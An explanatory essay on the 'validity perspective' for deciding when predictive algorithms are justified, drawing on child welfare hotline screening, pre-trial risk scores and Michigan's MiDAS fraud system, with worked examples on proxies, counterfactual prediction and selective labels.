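# The validity perspective on when a decision-making algorithm is justified (Coston, Kawakami, Zhu, Holstein and Heidari)

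## The paper's question and why it puts validity first

The validity perspective is a way of judging whether an organisation has good enough reason to use a predictive algorithm for a particular decision rather than do without one. Five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed it in 2022. They use "predictive algorithm" to mean a model fitted to past records that outputs a score or probability about a person, which an official then considers when deciding what happens to that person. Validity is a term from psychology and other social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask, for example, whether a questionnaire about depression really measures depression. The Carnegie Mellon group asks the same kind of question about software, and puts it ahead of the more familiar questions about fairness and transparency.

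### A hotline and a courtroom

Most of the paper's examples come from two public services. In child welfare, a teacher, neighbour or relative phones a hotline to report that a child may be in danger, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. In pre-trial release, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the trial. Both officials have little time to judge what is likely to happen, and agencies in both settings have started using models to help them.

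The best-known hotline model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so the score matters only for the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. The model uses birth records, earlier referrals, and the family's involvement with courts, jail and other county systems. For each child in the home, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. Software converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score is 18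 or above and at least one child is young enough, a "High Risk Protocol" notice replaces the number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor objects. For households with low scores and no young children, the tool recommends against investigating. The exact cut-offs have changed over the years.

The model's target, the outcome its developers trained it to predict, is therefore a court order. But screeners want to know about harm to the child, which no county database records directly. Social scientists call something unobservable like this a construct, and a recorded outcome that stands in for it a proxy. On Allegheny County's public web page about the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, officials describe the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". They are describing the construct, although the model was trained to predict only the proxy.

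The tool is still in use, and federal officials would like more places to have one like it. The Administration for Children and Families, the federal child welfare agency, argues that the manual questionnaires most agencies rely on have minimal predictive accuracy. In December 2025, it held a roundtable for 21 state and local agencies. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported that only four of the states there had counties with predictive models. In May 2026, according to StateScoop, the federal government offered states $6 million for predictive child welfare systems.

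The same problem arises in court. A judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime if released. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers train their models on re-arrest, or on re-arrest that led to a conviction.

### What went wrong in Michigan

The Carnegie Mellon group wrote partly in response to failures such as that of the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency began using in October 2013 to look for benefit fraud. MiDAS technically falls outside their definition, since its developers did not fit it to past records. It ran on "logic trees" that led to a finding of fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of a federal appeal. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* describes people who lost their homes and penalties of 400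 per cent of the disputed sum, which the state could take directly from wages and tax refunds.

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone, and it later reviewed the cases it had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases decided by the software alone, and 44 per cent in another 22,589 cases where staff had also been involved. The figure of 93 per cent that still circulates comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a report on an earlier check of only some of the cases. The agency began refunding $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court finally approved in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class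 Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

The reasons for the reversals matter more here than the percentages. In most of them the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Fraud requires intent, and the software had detected only overpayment. In other cases the claimant had not been overpaid at all. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed a batch of cases in which staff had taken part and attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to its averaging of wages over a whole quarter. If a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight, averaging her pay over thirteen weeks makes her seem to have earned $500 in every week for which she claimed.

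Even if an auditor had found that MiDAS had equal error rates for men and women, or for every ethnic group, that would not have justified using it.

### Should this algorithm exist?

Amanda Coston, the lead author, wrote *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* with Anna Kawakami, Haiyi Zhu, Ken Holstein and Hoda Heidari. They posted it online in June 2022 and published it at the 2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in Raleigh, North Carolina. Their backgrounds are in machine learning, human-computer interaction and quantitative social science, and the paper draws on their several years of work with county and state agencies.

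Coston and colleagues ask whether a given algorithm should exist at all. Two groups of researchers had already come close to this question. The first, mostly critics of technology, had argued that the right response to a social problem is sometimes to refuse to build anything. The second had produced many practical aids for responsible AI, including fairness toolkits, checklists, and standard forms for developers to document a model or dataset. Coston and colleagues take up the first group's question and try to put it in a practical form, like the second group's tools.

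Coston et al. object that most of the toolmakers' work takes deployment as the default. A team that fills in a fairness checklist learns how to improve what it is building, but seldom reaches an item that could lead it to stop. The objection seems fair for documentation forms and software toolkits, which presuppose a model to document or test. It is less fair to impact assessments, which an agency is supposed to complete before deployment, although an assessment has much the same problem if nobody expects it to end in a "no".

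For justified use, their name for having good enough reason to build or deploy, they propose three questions, to be taken in sequence:

1. Does the algorithm predict what it is supposed to predict? This is validity, which they define as how closely a measure, test or model reflects the construct its designer intends.
2. Does the system comply with the values of its stakeholders, such as fairness, privacy and transparency? This they call value alignment. (The phrase has a wider meaning elsewhere in AI research.)
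3. Do the outputs stay consistent across users, occasions and conditions? This is reliability.

The paper describes its criteria as a minimum and says that they overlap. The overlap is clearest between reliability and validity. A thermometer that gives a different reading each time cannot be a valid measure of temperature, and an algorithm that is unreliable enough is likewise invalid. But even a highly consistent procedure can be invalid, as with MiDAS's fixed rule of treating every unreturned questionnaire as fraud.

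### Why validity comes before fairness

The argument for putting validity first rests on how auditors usually test for fairness. They compare a model's predictions with the outcomes recorded later and check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. This treats the recorded outcome as the truth, but in many public services it is a proxy for the construct the model is meant to predict. Where the two differ, the test measures errors in predicting the proxy. Auditors can therefore draw conclusions about fairness with respect to the construct only after someone has established validity by showing that the proxy tracks the construct.

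Re-arrest is a good test because people of different races face different chances of arrest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court releases 1,000 people from each of two neighbourhoods, and that 200 in each commit an offence. Police patrol the second neighbourhood more heavily, so they arrest 120 of the offenders there and 60 in the first. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will give average risks of 6 per cent for the first group and 12 per cent for the second. An auditor who checks whether predicted rates match recorded rates in each group will find an exact match and pass the model. Yet the two groups were equally likely to offend, and the judge now believes that the second is twice as dangerous as the first.

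The problem gets worse if a better model gives the correct figure for reoffending, 20 per cent in both neighbourhoods. Measured against the arrest records, this model overpredicts by 14 points in the first neighbourhood and by 8 in the second, so the same auditor who approved the misleading model reports that the accurate one is biased against the first neighbourhood.

The argument does not cover every fairness check. Some checks need no recorded outcome, because they only count how often officials take an action against each group. Rittenhouse and colleagues provide an example from Allegheny County. Before the tool arrived, a referral that involved a Black child was about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one that involved a White child, and they estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. They also find that false positives and false negatives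 fell for children of both races, but the argument does apply to this finding, because they count errors by looking at later removals from home. A sceptic who doubts that removals track harm can accept the first finding and suspend judgement on the second.

Coston and colleagues concede that a perfect match between data and purpose is generally out of reach and that the degree of mismatch is what counts. "Validity first" is therefore more workable if it means that anyone who reports a fairness result should explain what the recorded outcome stands for and how far it can be trusted. If a model's validity had to be beyond doubt before anyone could discuss fairness, that discussion could never begin.

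### Who chooses the construct?

The main objection is that someone must choose a construct before validity can be assessed, since Coston and her colleagues define validity as fit with the construct the designer intends. In child welfare, that choice is hardly technical. More than three quarters of the American children placed in foster care enter it on allegations of neglect, according to a United Nations report cited by StateScoop, and many of those allegations arise from unstable housing, too little food or no access to a doctor. Whether to call these conditions neglect or poverty depends on what the state may demand of parents, which correlations in the data can't settle.

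The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made a broader version of this point when it audited the Allegheny tool, using data and model weights that the county had supplied. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that design choices developers treat as technical are in effect policy decisions. One example is the household score. The model makes a prediction for each child, but the screener gets one result for the family, which depends on the highest prediction. Under that rule, 33 per cent of Black households in the test data would have counted as high risk, against 20 per cent of other households. Another example is the use of juvenile probation records, which appear in 27 per cent of referrals involving Black households and 9 per cent of the rest. When the auditors retrained the model without these records, its AUC fell slightly, from 0.739 to 0.737. AUC is the probability that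 the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not. Among families with such a record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10 per cent.

The probation result makes it hard to settle validity before turning to values. The two models are practically equal by the developers' own measure, so that measure gives no basis for choosing between them, yet the choice makes a real difference to families. The ACLU auditors also question the measure itself. The agency helps bring about removals, partly in response to the score, so the tool may have helped make a "correct" prediction come true. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that investigators never see the score, which weakens the worry but does not eliminate it, because the score still affects which families are investigated.

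Coston and colleagues in effect grant much of this when they allow that their criteria overlap. If stakeholders' values help decide what counts as harm, then part of the second question has to be answered before anyone can properly ask the first. Once the construct is defined, though, the argument for putting validity first holds even for people who dislike the construct. A county may define harm to a child in a way that the ACLU would reject, but whether court-ordered removals track harm under that definition is still an empirical question.

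## What validity means for a predictive algorithm

Psychologists have spent decades on questions like whether court-ordered removals are a good measure of harm to children, and they have terms for the ways a measure can succeed or fail. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* borrows seven of these terms. The table gives each term's meaning in social science and its counterpart for a predictive algorithm, with examples from child welfare.

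| Kind of validity | In social science | For a predictive algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measure looks like a measure of the construct | The target and inputs look sensible for the decision |
| Content | Experts judge that the measure represents the construct well | Experts judge that the target, such as removal from home, represents harm well |
| Convergent | Two measures of the same construct agree when taken at the same time | The target agrees with an accepted measure of harm, if one exists |
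| Discriminant | Measures of things that should be unrelated are in fact unrelated | The model can tell harm apart from something related but different, such as poverty |
| Predictive | The measure predicts a related event later on | Other signs of harm, such as injuries, follow high scores |
| Internal | A study's claims hold in the setting of the study | The inputs have a defensible causal connection with the target |
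| External | A study's claims hold for other people, places and times | The model works for the families, places and years in which the agency will use it |

Internal and external validity come from research on experiments. The other five are aspects of construct validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what its designer intends.

### Face validity and internal validity

Face validity is a weak requirement. Coston and colleagues compare it to a hypothesis test because failing is a reason to reject a measure, but passing doesn't confirm that the measure is valid. A model that "predicts" criminality from photographs of faces fails. Bad proxies usually pass, since people rarely choose a proxy that looks implausible.

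The first version of the Allegheny tool contained a plausible proxy of this sort. Alongside the removal model, a second model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Until November 2018, screeners saw whichever model's score was higher. Repeat calls may be a sign of trouble, but they may also come from relatives in a custody dispute, as Allegheny County explained when it dropped the second model. That model also tended to overrepresent Black children, and when the developers compared its scores with hospital records of injuries, it added nothing to the removal model.

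Of the kinds of validity, internal validity changes most when applied to predictive algorithms. Coston and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1957 article on experiments for the concept, and they start close to its older sense by requiring acceptable accuracy within the training environment. But in their proposed questions for agencies, they ask for a causal connection between inputs and target. This is a different requirement, because an input can predict something well without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. They do allow indirect connections. Race, for example, can help to predict deaths from COVID-19 because it affects access to healthcare.

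The older sense is worth keeping, because developers can misjudge a model's accuracy even on their own data. Allegheny's developers first reported an AUC of about 0.77 to 0.78. They later found that this was too high, because they had let some siblings be split between the training and test data and so had tested the model partly on families it was trained on. A demand for causal connections makes more sense as a way to protect external validity, since a coincidental correlation in one county may disappear in another.

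### Hospital injuries as a check on the score

For predictive validity, Coston and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who developed the tool, and three colleagues. The researchers linked the county's referral records to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh records for 47,305 children. Among children with scores in the top 5 per cent, 14.5 in every 100 later had a hospital visit for an injury, against 4.9 in every 100 in the bottom half. For injuries from abuse, the figures were 2.0 and 0.2. As a placebo test, they also compared the scores with cancer, which a measure of maltreatment should not predict, and found no association. They concluded that removal into foster care is a reasonable proxy for harm.

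This is better evidence than another check against removals, because a caseworker's decision to remove a child does not cause the child's injuries. The result therefore weakens the suspicion that the model predicts only the agency's own behaviour, but it does not establish that high-scoring families maltreat their children. Bad housing, for instance, could raise the chance of both an accident and a removal. Injuries are also a poor guide to neglect, which accounts for most of the reports where the score matters, and 98% of the highest-scoring children had no hospital visit for abuse.

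The county's 2019 methodology report, which covers an earlier round of the same kind of check, gives more reason for caution. The developers compared the odds of a later hospital visit for high-risk referrals with the odds for all others. For injuries of any kind, the odds ratio was 1.89 among non-Black children and 1.41 among Black children. For injuries from abuse, the ratios were 1.60 and 1.23. The score therefore predicted injury less well for Black children, whose households it flags more often.

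There was also a problem with the placebo outcome, cancer visits, which should have had no link with high-risk referrals. Among non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk referral (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), which is about as strong as the link with abuse. The estimate is imprecise because cancer is rare in children, and there was no clear link in the sample as a whole. Still, the county's conclusion that the tool identifies "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only" goes further than its figures support.

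### A property of the model or of its use?

Even perfect hospital evidence would not show whether children are better off when a screener sees the score. Psychologists disagree about whether that is a question of validity.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint reference work of three American associations (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test", whereas Coston and colleagues write of a valid model, as though validity were something a model has or lacks. In one example from the *Standards*, a school district gives children a readiness test and keeps the low scorers out of kindergarten. The scores may predict very well which children will cope, but the district needs different evidence to claim that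 its policy does the most good, because the low scorers may be the ones who would gain most from attending. Similarly, the families most likely to lose a child to foster care are not necessarily the ones an investigation would help most.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called the traditional division into content, criterion and construct validity fragmented and incomplete, especially because it left out the social consequences of using scores. He wanted a broader concept of construct validity that included them. Coston and colleagues cite him and agree that construct validity includes consequences, but none of the tests they list for it covers them. They put the longer-term effects of deployment under reliability instead.

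The *Standards* offer a workable rule that a bad consequence counts against validity if someone can trace it to a flaw in the measurement. Higher investigation rates for Black families would count against the validity of Allegheny's score if they arose because the score predicts removals, which reflect the agency's habits as well as harm. The higher rates alone would not make the score invalid.

Researchers can get direct evidence about consequences. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child welfare workers had access to an algorithm for one group of children but not for a control group. The workers were free to ignore it, and they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions. The children in the first group had 21 per cent fewer hospitalisations for injury, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. This supports the use of scores by workers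 with full discretion, but gives weaker support to a rule like Allegheny's High Risk Protocol, which makes investigation the default.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that validity is a property of the test. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury rise. This definition fits prediction badly, so it offers Coston and colleagues less support than it might seem to. Harm that a child suffers next year cannot cause a score that software calculates today. One could reply that the score measures present danger, but then the inputs would have to be effects of that danger, and many of them, such as birth records, look more like causes or correlates. A highly accurate forecast could therefore still be an invalid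 measurement under this definition.

Bandalos (2018) observes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition of validity satisfies everyone in this debate. This is not a serious problem for Coston and colleagues, because their larger question already concerns the use of an algorithm for a given decision. Their narrow definition also has an advantage, since it prevents an agency from citing good results as proof that its model predicts what it is claimed to predict. The drawback is that a team could answer every question about construct validity without finding out whether the scores help anyone.

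Other researchers have since applied validity to evaluating machine learning in general. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), propose that evaluators start with the claim they want to make about an AI system and then determine what evidence would support it. Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), use construct validity to determine when a benchmark score supports a conclusion about more than performance on that benchmark.

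### A statistical test of discriminant validity

The psychologist Lee Cronbach held that the way to validate an interpretation is to try to falsify it, as Greg Thompson and two co-authors recount in the education magazine Kappan. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns this idea into a statistical procedure. It is meant to detect a model that predicts something it shouldn't, such as an admissions model that mostly picks out applicants of one race. The procedure has five steps:

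1. The analyst chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are recorded outcomes that reasonably stand in for the construct, and an impermissible proxy, such as race. All of them must be yes-or-no variables.
2. On held-out data, the analyst calibrates the model's score separately for each variable. This means fitting a curve, 1/(1 + exp(*As* + *B*)), that converts a score *s* into a probability. A single admissions score thus becomes both a probability of good grades and a probability that the applicant is white.
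3. For each person, the analyst calculates a loss on each variable. The usual choice is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. A forecast of 90 per cent costs 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.
4. With one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the loss on the impermissible proxy and applies a standard test for paired differences (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test). With several, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the impermissible proxy ranks worse than chance would allow.
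5. If the model predicts the impermissible proxy significantly worse, the verdict is "discriminant". Otherwise it is "indiscriminant", which Coston treats as inconclusive.

The verdict is asymmetric because the procedure assumes that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as a permissible one unless strong evidence shows otherwise. An "indiscriminant" verdict may mean that the model is bad or only that the sample is too small.

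Coston first tries the procedure on American law school records. A simple model uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible proxies are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passes for gender, which it predicts worse than all three proxies for 45.7 per cent of people. It does not pass for race, which it predicts better than all three proxies for 91 per cent of people, with a p-value of about 1. Coston then tests a model trained for fairness, in which a second network is trained to predict race from the first network's internal representation and the first is trained to prevent this. That model doesn't pass for race either.

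The second trial uses COMPAS, a commercial risk score, with records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy is re-arrest within two years, though Coston stresses that it is a poor one and that the data cover only defendants who had the chance to reoffend. When the impermissible proxy is being under 25, the p-value is again about 1. For race it is 0.0255. Because Coston is testing two hypotheses, the threshold for the smaller p-value drops from 0.05 to 0.025, and COMPAS narrowly fails. It would have passed if Coston had tested race alone. The paper's appendix lists the race comparison as a pass, with a p-value near zero, so the failure deserves little weight.

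### How unequal base rates affect the verdict

Some variables are easier to forecast than others, even for a model that contains no information. In the law school data, 93 per cent of people are white, whereas about half have first-year grades above the median. After calibration, a useless model would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white and a 50 per cent chance of good grades. Its expected log loss is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people for whom the variable is true. That comes to 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. The useless model would therefore appear to predict race better by 0.44, compared with the gap of 0.50 that Coston reports for the real model.

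Squared error, which the appendix offers as an alternative, has the same problem. Constant forecasts produce a gap of 0.185, close to the reported 0.19. A useless model would also produce similar rankings. If fewer than 93 per cent of students passed the bar, as the reported figures suggest, it would predict race best for 93 per cent of people and worst for the other 7 per cent, compared with 91 and 5 per cent for the real model.

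Coston argues that separate calibration prevents distortions from base rates. Calibration does put the forecasts on a common probability scale, but it also builds each base rate into them through the constant *B* in the curve. The appendix has no check that would reveal this. Coston runs one control that uses final grades as the impermissible proxy, but it compares them with first-year grades, and both are close to evenly split. The most telling result is for family income. About 8 per cent of people are in the top income bracket, and the model can barely identify them (its AUC is 0.54, where 0.5 is chance). Yet its loss is lower on income than on grades for 92 per cent of people, which is the share outside the top bracket.

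Some concern about race remains. Subtracting 0.44 from 0.50 leaves 0.06, so the simple model still improves on a constant forecast by more for race than for first-year grades. AUC, which does not depend on base rates, is also higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63). For the fairness-trained model, though, AUC for race falls to 0.64, within the permissible proxies' range of 0.60 to 0.65. That is a large change, but the p-value is about 1 in both cases.

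Base rates could also explain the COMPAS result on age. Defendants under 25 make up 31 per cent of the highest-scoring quarter. Coston does not give their share of all defendants, but it must be lower, because younger defendants tend to score higher. If it were 24 per cent, and about half of all defendants were re-arrested, constant forecasts would produce the whole reported gap of 0.14. The AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age, so it is still unclear how far the score measures anything besides youth.

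In child welfare the distortion could run in the opposite direction, which would be more dangerous. Suppose a court removes 10 per cent of the children in a county's records, and half of the children in those records are Black. A constant forecast has an expected loss of 0.33 on removal and 0.69 on race. The procedure would then label a model with no information about removal and a moderate amount about race "discriminant", a label it is supposed to make hard to get. Analysts could avoid this by comparing how much the model improves on a constant forecast for each variable, instead of comparing raw losses.

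## How predictive algorithms lose validity

Many predictive algorithms go wrong before training, when a team chooses the inputs, target and data. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* calls the resulting problems attribute misalignment when the inputs are unsuitable, target misalignment when the target outcome differs from what the agency wants to know, and population misalignment when the data are about the wrong people.

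### Inputs with no link to the outcome

Inputs with no causal link to the outcome threaten both internal and external validity. A model that "predicts" criminality from faces lacks face validity, but it could still look accurate in testing. If the pictures of convicts came from police files and the rest from company websites, the model could separate them by lighting and background. It would then fail on pictures all taken with one camera.

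The requirement for a causal link is lenient, though, because an indirect link is enough. The link between race and deaths from COVID-19 qualifies, for example, even though researchers do not fully understand it. Someone can suggest an indirect link for almost any input, so the requirement excludes few inputs other than absurd ones.

### Targets that differ from the goal

A poor target damages construct validity and is harder to spot. Developers of healthcare models have sometimes used medical costs as a proxy for health, but costs depend on how much care patients receive as well as how ill they are. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan found that, in an algorithm for managing population health, costs understated how ill Black patients were because of racial bias in healthcare. More data of the same kind would not have helped, since even perfect predictions of cost can be poor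 measures of health.

A proxy may also measure outcomes over a different period from the one that matters for the decision. In *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) point out that child welfare workers decide whether to investigate by considering immediate threats to a child's safety, while the usual tool predicts long-term placement outside the home. A worker who overrides a low score because a child is in immediate danger may be right even if the score is accurate about the next two years. Kawakami and colleagues see a similar gap in healthcare, where clinicians consider urgent medical needs and a model may predict later costs.

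Officials often have several goals. A hotline screener wants to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and a model trained on only one of these goals may do worse in practice than its test results suggest. Economists call this omitted payoff bias. Better accuracy on the chosen goal does not remove this bias, and could make it worse if officials start to neglect the other goal.

### When the decision changes the outcome

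Even a perfect measure of harm can mislead if past decisions affected how much harm occurred. Suppose, with invented figures, that a county receives reports about two groups of families:

| | Harm if left alone | Harm if investigated | Share investigated | Harm in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 90% | 13% |
| Group B | 20% | 15% | 10% | 19.5% |

The last column is a weighted average. For group A it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13, and for group B it is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.5. A model that fits these records perfectly will rank group B as higher risk, although group A has twice the risk without investigation. Group A's recorded harm is lower because the county has investigated it more. If the groups are equal in size and the county swaps their investigation rates in response to this ranking, average harm rises from about 16 per cent to about 26 per cent.

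The remedy is counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would happen under a specified decision. Coston, Mishler and colleagues apply it to hotline screening in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome *Y* for families with recorded features *X*. Their model estimates E[*Y*⁰ | *X*], where *Y*⁰ is the outcome if nobody investigates. The simplest way to estimate this is to train only on families that the county did not investigate, which in the example gives the correct 40 and 20 per cent.

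Three assumptions justify this step. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome. Every kind of family must have had some chance of not being investigated. The records must contain everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the outcome, a condition called no unmeasured confounding.

Testing the model needs similar care, because the families left alone may not resemble the rest. To estimate average harm without investigation, the researchers average this quantity over all families:

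*s*(*X*) + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − π(*X*))] × (*Y* − *s*(*X*))

Here *s*(*X*) is the counterfactual model's prediction, *T* is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if not, and π(*X*) is the estimated chance of an investigation. For an investigated family, the second term is zero, so the formula gives the prediction unchanged. For a family that was not investigated, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied to make up for similar families whose outcome without investigation is unknown. In group A the county did not investigate one family in ten, so each error is multiplied by ten. If the model had wrongly predicted 30 per cent there, the correction would raise the average to the correct 40 per cent. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either *s* or π is right.

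The researchers compared an ordinary model with a counterfactual one on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. The ordinary model looked better when tested in the usual way, against recorded outcomes, but the doubly robust test favoured the counterfactual model. That test relies on the same assumptions as the counterfactual model, so a separate check on children whom the county later removed from home is more persuasive. If each model had screened in half of all calls, the ordinary model would have included just over 50 per cent of these cases and the counterfactual model 73 per cent. The ordinary model's AUC for predicting removal was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.62 for the counterfactual model.

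But the researchers had to change the target to do this, because removal is recorded only for investigated families and so can't be used to estimate what happens without an investigation. They instead used a repeat call to the hotline within six months, a noisy proxy that Allegheny County itself abandoned in 2018. The method corrected for the effect of investigations, but the new target was less closely linked to harm. Hospital records cover both investigated and uninvestigated families but contain little information about neglect.

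Decisions that change outcomes also distort the results of fairness tests. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring guarantees a pass but clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. The tutored boys pass, and an auditor who compares the predictions with exam results counts their predicted failures as false alarms and concludes that the model is biased against boys.

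### Information that nobody recorded

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding cannot be tested and often looks doubtful. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of homelessness services, where caseworkers learn things in conversation that they never record. If caseworkers gave housing to the people whose unrecorded circumstances were worst, the people they turned away were safer than their files suggest. A model trained on those turned away will then underestimate the risk to the people caseworkers would have put first.

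Developers can correct for the missing information during training if the training data include it, even if officials won't have it when they use the model. If nobody recorded it, analysts can estimate a range instead of a single value. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) do this in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* by assuming a limit on how far unseen outcomes differ from seen ones among people with the same recorded features.

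Suppose that, in both groups of families, those the county investigated would otherwise have had between half and twice the harm rate of similar families left alone. In group A the county left 10 per cent alone, and 40 per cent of those suffered harm, so the rate for the other 90 per cent would have been between 20 and 80 per cent. Without any investigations, group A's overall rate would therefore be at least 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 per cent. In group B the county left 90 per cent alone, with 20 per cent harm, so the overall rate would be at most 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22 per cent. The two ranges meet only at 22 per cent, so the conclusion that group A is more dangerous holds unless hidden factors could change the risk by more than a factor of two. A county can discuss whether that is plausible, which is more useful than a general warning about confounding.

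With real data, the ranges can be wide. Rambachan and his co-authors studied 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which knew about defaults only for the roughly one-third it had funded. If no hidden factors made unfunded applicants more or less likely to default than similar funded ones, a standard credit score had an AUC of 0.637. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The researchers also built a score that allowed for unfunded applicants to be up to twice as likely to default. If a lender funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would reverse its decision on 10.1 per cent of applications.

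Other remedies bring in outside information or a different assumption:

- Where courts assign judges at random, lenient judges release defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, and the outcomes of those defendants help to fill the gap.
- Edmonds and colleagues choose the risk score that performs best in the worst case, within a limit that the analyst sets on hidden influences. On partly simulated data, this cut calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual rates) by up to 28.9 per cent compared with traditional methods, and by up to 9.8 per cent compared with the best recent one.
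- *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment hid whether they would have recovered. For these uncertain cases, it tests models against experts' guesses about what would have happened.

All of these require judgement. A caseworkers' supervisor may know roughly how much goes unrecorded, but an analyst with only the data cannot find out.

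### Data about the wrong people

Besides changing an outcome, as an investigation does, a decision can prevent anyone from seeing it, as when a bank refuses a loan. Banks learn about defaults only from the borrowers they fund, and courts learn about re-arrest before trial only from the defendants they release. This is the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes past bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. Selective labels damage predictive and external validity, because a model that performs well on the people in the data may not perform as well on everyone it will score.

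Fairness results are especially vulnerable. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show why with the example of a lender that has set a higher bar for one group. The members of that group who got loans are more creditworthy than the group as a whole. If an analyst uses only past borrowers to adjust a model until creditworthy borrowers in both groups have the same chance of approval, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group will be too strict for its ordinary applicants. The model will then continue the old discrimination even though it passes the fairness test.

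Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in records of New York City's stop-and-frisk policing. A classifier with equal error rates among the people police had stopped still had significantly unequal error rates among the city's residents. In lending, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) found that disparities among approved applicants notably understated those among all applicants. A bank that audits a model on the loans it has made may therefore underestimate the model's disparities. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also rejects disparity among accepted people as a training objective, but notes that comparing acceptance rates avoids the problem because it doesn't require outcome data.

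Retraining can make a model worse, because the deployed model affects whose outcomes the next one learns from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that training only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one. In its example, the model accepts only people with one value of a feature, and they all have the same outcome. Retraining on them pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

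### Reweighting the sample

If analysts know the features of everyone the model will score, they can often correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a model makes errors on 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another. The groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the test sample, so the measured error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 per cent. But the groups are equal in size where the agency plans to use the model. Analysts would therefore count each person in the first group 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each person in the second 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, which raises the estimated error to 20 per cent.

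Reweighting works only if the error rate within each group is the same in both places. More generally, it requires that no unrecorded factor affect both who is in the sample and what happens to them. If the second group's error were 40 per cent in the new place, the true figure would be 25 per cent, and reweighting the old sample would not reveal it. Reweighting also cannot help if the sample contains nobody from a group.

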